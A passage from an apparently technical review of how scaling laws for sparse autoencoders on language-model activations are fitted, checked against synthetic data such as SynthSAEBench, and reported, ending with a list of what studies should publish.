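The result is a range of floors, each with its own exponent. Mlodozeniec and Frei offer a more rigorous version, an algorithm that gives guaranteed bounds on the loss that any near-best fit predicts at a chosen size, as long as the parameters lie within a stated range. It handles a floor plus one or more power laws, so it applies directly to an autoencoder curve at fixed k.

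A study should also describe its fitting procedure, because the quality of the fit can depend on it. On four sets of language-model runs, a standard search from a grid of starting points ended with a fitting error 2 to 180 per cent above the minimum. A finer grid usually helped, but on the Llama 3 data a coarse grid of 32 starting points found a better fit than one of 3,125.

### What users of released autoencoders can correct

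Many groups can't afford to train a million-latent autoencoder, but they can measure public ones with little compute. Zaher and colleagues used a single A100 GPU to extract activations and estimate geometry for their Gemma study, and the curve fitting took minutes on ordinary processors.

After training, such a group can still interpolate to a common L0, recompute both error measures on the same tokens, and count live latents over the same window at every width. It can also fit every layer over the same pair of widths and show the results with and without any dropped points.

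It can't correct the learning rate, the number of training tokens or how the activations were scaled during training, and it can't recover what the dead latents might have learned. It also can't add missing widths without training new autoencoders at those widths.

The group can't remove these errors, but it can test whether they matter. Zaher and colleagues added random noise to every exponent 2,000 times and used curvature and intrinsic dimension to predict the exponents in held-out blocks of layers. The average R² fell only from 0.858 to 0.852 in the 2B model and from 0.913 to 0.894 in the 9B model. However, the noise was only as large as the small change in exponent between two bodies of text. A 5 per cent training excess at the wider autoencoder would move a 2B exponent more than ten times as far, so the group should repeat the test with noise of that size. It should also test errors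 that grow with curvature or depth, since random noise doesn't reproduce a training problem that affects neighbouring layers in the same way.

Another check is to continue training one narrow and one wide autoencoder for a few hundred million tokens. If the wide one's loss falls by a larger percentage, the published curve is probably too flat. This is only a rough guide, because restarting the optimiser or changing the learning rate can also lower the loss.

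A study should state the set of autoencoders, the range of widths and the form of the fit that its claim covers. Zaher and colleagues do this well by limiting their exponents to the released Gemma Scope family under its own training schedule. With invented numbers, a study could claim: "Between the released autoencoders with 16,384 and 65,536 latents, trained on 4 and 8 billion tokens, error at an L0 of 50 fell with a no-floor exponent of 0.15." The same data would not support the claim that the layer "has a scaling exponent of 0.15", and two widths are too few to support any claim about its floor.

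### Synthetic data as a control

Nobody knows the correct exponent or floor for real activations. Synthetic data can provide a known answer, so a team can use it to check its training and fitting methods before applying them to a language model.

*SynthSAEBench* is a public toolkit for making such data. Its standard dataset has 16,384 features, each with its own direction in a 768-dimensional space, and an average of 34 are active at once. Some features tend to occur together, and others can appear only when a more general "parent" feature is active. Because the features are known, researchers can measure how many of them an autoencoder finds, in addition to how well it reconstructs the data. A standard run uses an autoencoder with 4,096 latents and takes 15 to 20 minutes on one H100 GPU.

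A scaling study could use the toolkit for two tests, the first on data with no loss floor. Suppose the i-th most common of about a million features occurs with frequency proportional to i^(−1.18), and k is large enough to cover the active ones. In the simplest case described by Michaud and colleagues, infinitely many features would give an exponent of 0.18. With a million, the local exponent rises from 0.23 at 256 latents to 0.29 at 4,096 because the features start to run out. A team should compare its losses with the summed frequency of the features left out at each width. This curve steepens with width, so a fitted floor would point to a problem in training or fitting.

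The second test adds random noise with a known share of the variance. Autoencoders reconstruct pure noise very slowly, so the fitted floor should be close to that share. If a team's fitting procedure can't recover this known floor, its estimate of the floor for a language model deserves little trust.

The toolkit generates about 300,000 samples per second with 16,384 features, but only 7,000 with a million features. Generating the 200 million samples in a standard run would then take about eight hours instead of 11 minutes, which is still manageable if several autoencoders train on the same samples.

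When the features are known, researchers can also check whether a lower error is misleading. Matching pursuit autoencoders, which choose their active latents one at a time, explained the most variance on the standard dataset but recovered the features poorly. When the researchers made the feature directions overlap more, these autoencoders explained even more of the variance but recovered the features less well. A scaling study on synthetic data should therefore plot both error and feature recovery against width.

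We can't yet learn much about scaling from the published results, because every autoencoder had 4,096 latents and a learning rate of 0.0003. The benchmark also assumes that every feature is a straight direction, and nobody knows how many features a real model has or how strongly they are correlated. Its developers describe it as a lower bar, since a design that fails on such convenient data is unlikely to succeed on a language model, but a design that passes may still fail on one. The curved surfaces that Zaher and colleagues built test a kind of structure the benchmark leaves out.

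### What to publish

A reader who wants to check a fitted curve needs at least:

- the loss and average L0 of every run, including runs left out of the fit
- the tokens, batch size and convergence test for each run
- the learning rate of each run and the full results of the sweeps
- the number of live latents and the token window used to count them
- the constants that scale the activations and normalise the error
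- every dropped point, the rule for dropping it, and the fit with it restored
- the quantity the fit minimises, its starting values and the range of near-best fits

For the 25-run study, most of this fits in a 25-row table. Li's paper on attribution graphs includes a smaller table of this kind, which lists the width, k, training budget and unexplained variance of each pair of autoencoders. The table gives the budget of one public release as "none stated", so even the token count can be missing.

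There seems to be no reporting standard specifically for SAE scaling laws, but general ones cover some of what a study should report. The survey by Li and colleagues ends with a checklist for scaling studies of any kind, grouped under the form of the law, the training setup, data collection and the fitting algorithm. Its items include the range of model sizes, the choice of training settings, changes to the error measure, starting values and validation of the law. Such a checklist is needed because, of the 51 papers they surveyed, 40 described their training setup but only 19 provided analysis code and 17 provided scores or trained models. A version for autoencoders would also need entries for the activation site, sparsity, dead latents and normalisation.

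The machine-learning conference NeurIPS also has a checklist, which Zaher and colleagues include in their paper. It covers training settings and how the researchers chose them, error bars and what they measure, and the compute for each run. These questions are useful, but they are broad enough that a paper could answer them all well and still leave out the loss at each width.

*SAEBench* (2025) is a set of tests for trained autoencoders, including how well single latents detect known concepts, how easily a language model can explain them, and whether they help remove unwanted knowledge from a model. These tests could show whether wider autoencoders have more useful latents, which the loss alone can't. But *SynthSAEBench* reports that several of the scores vary a lot between runs, so measuring a trend with width would require repeated runs with different seeds. A score for a finished autoencoder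 also can't show whether its learning rate suited its width or whether it had stopped improving, so benchmark results can't replace the training records.
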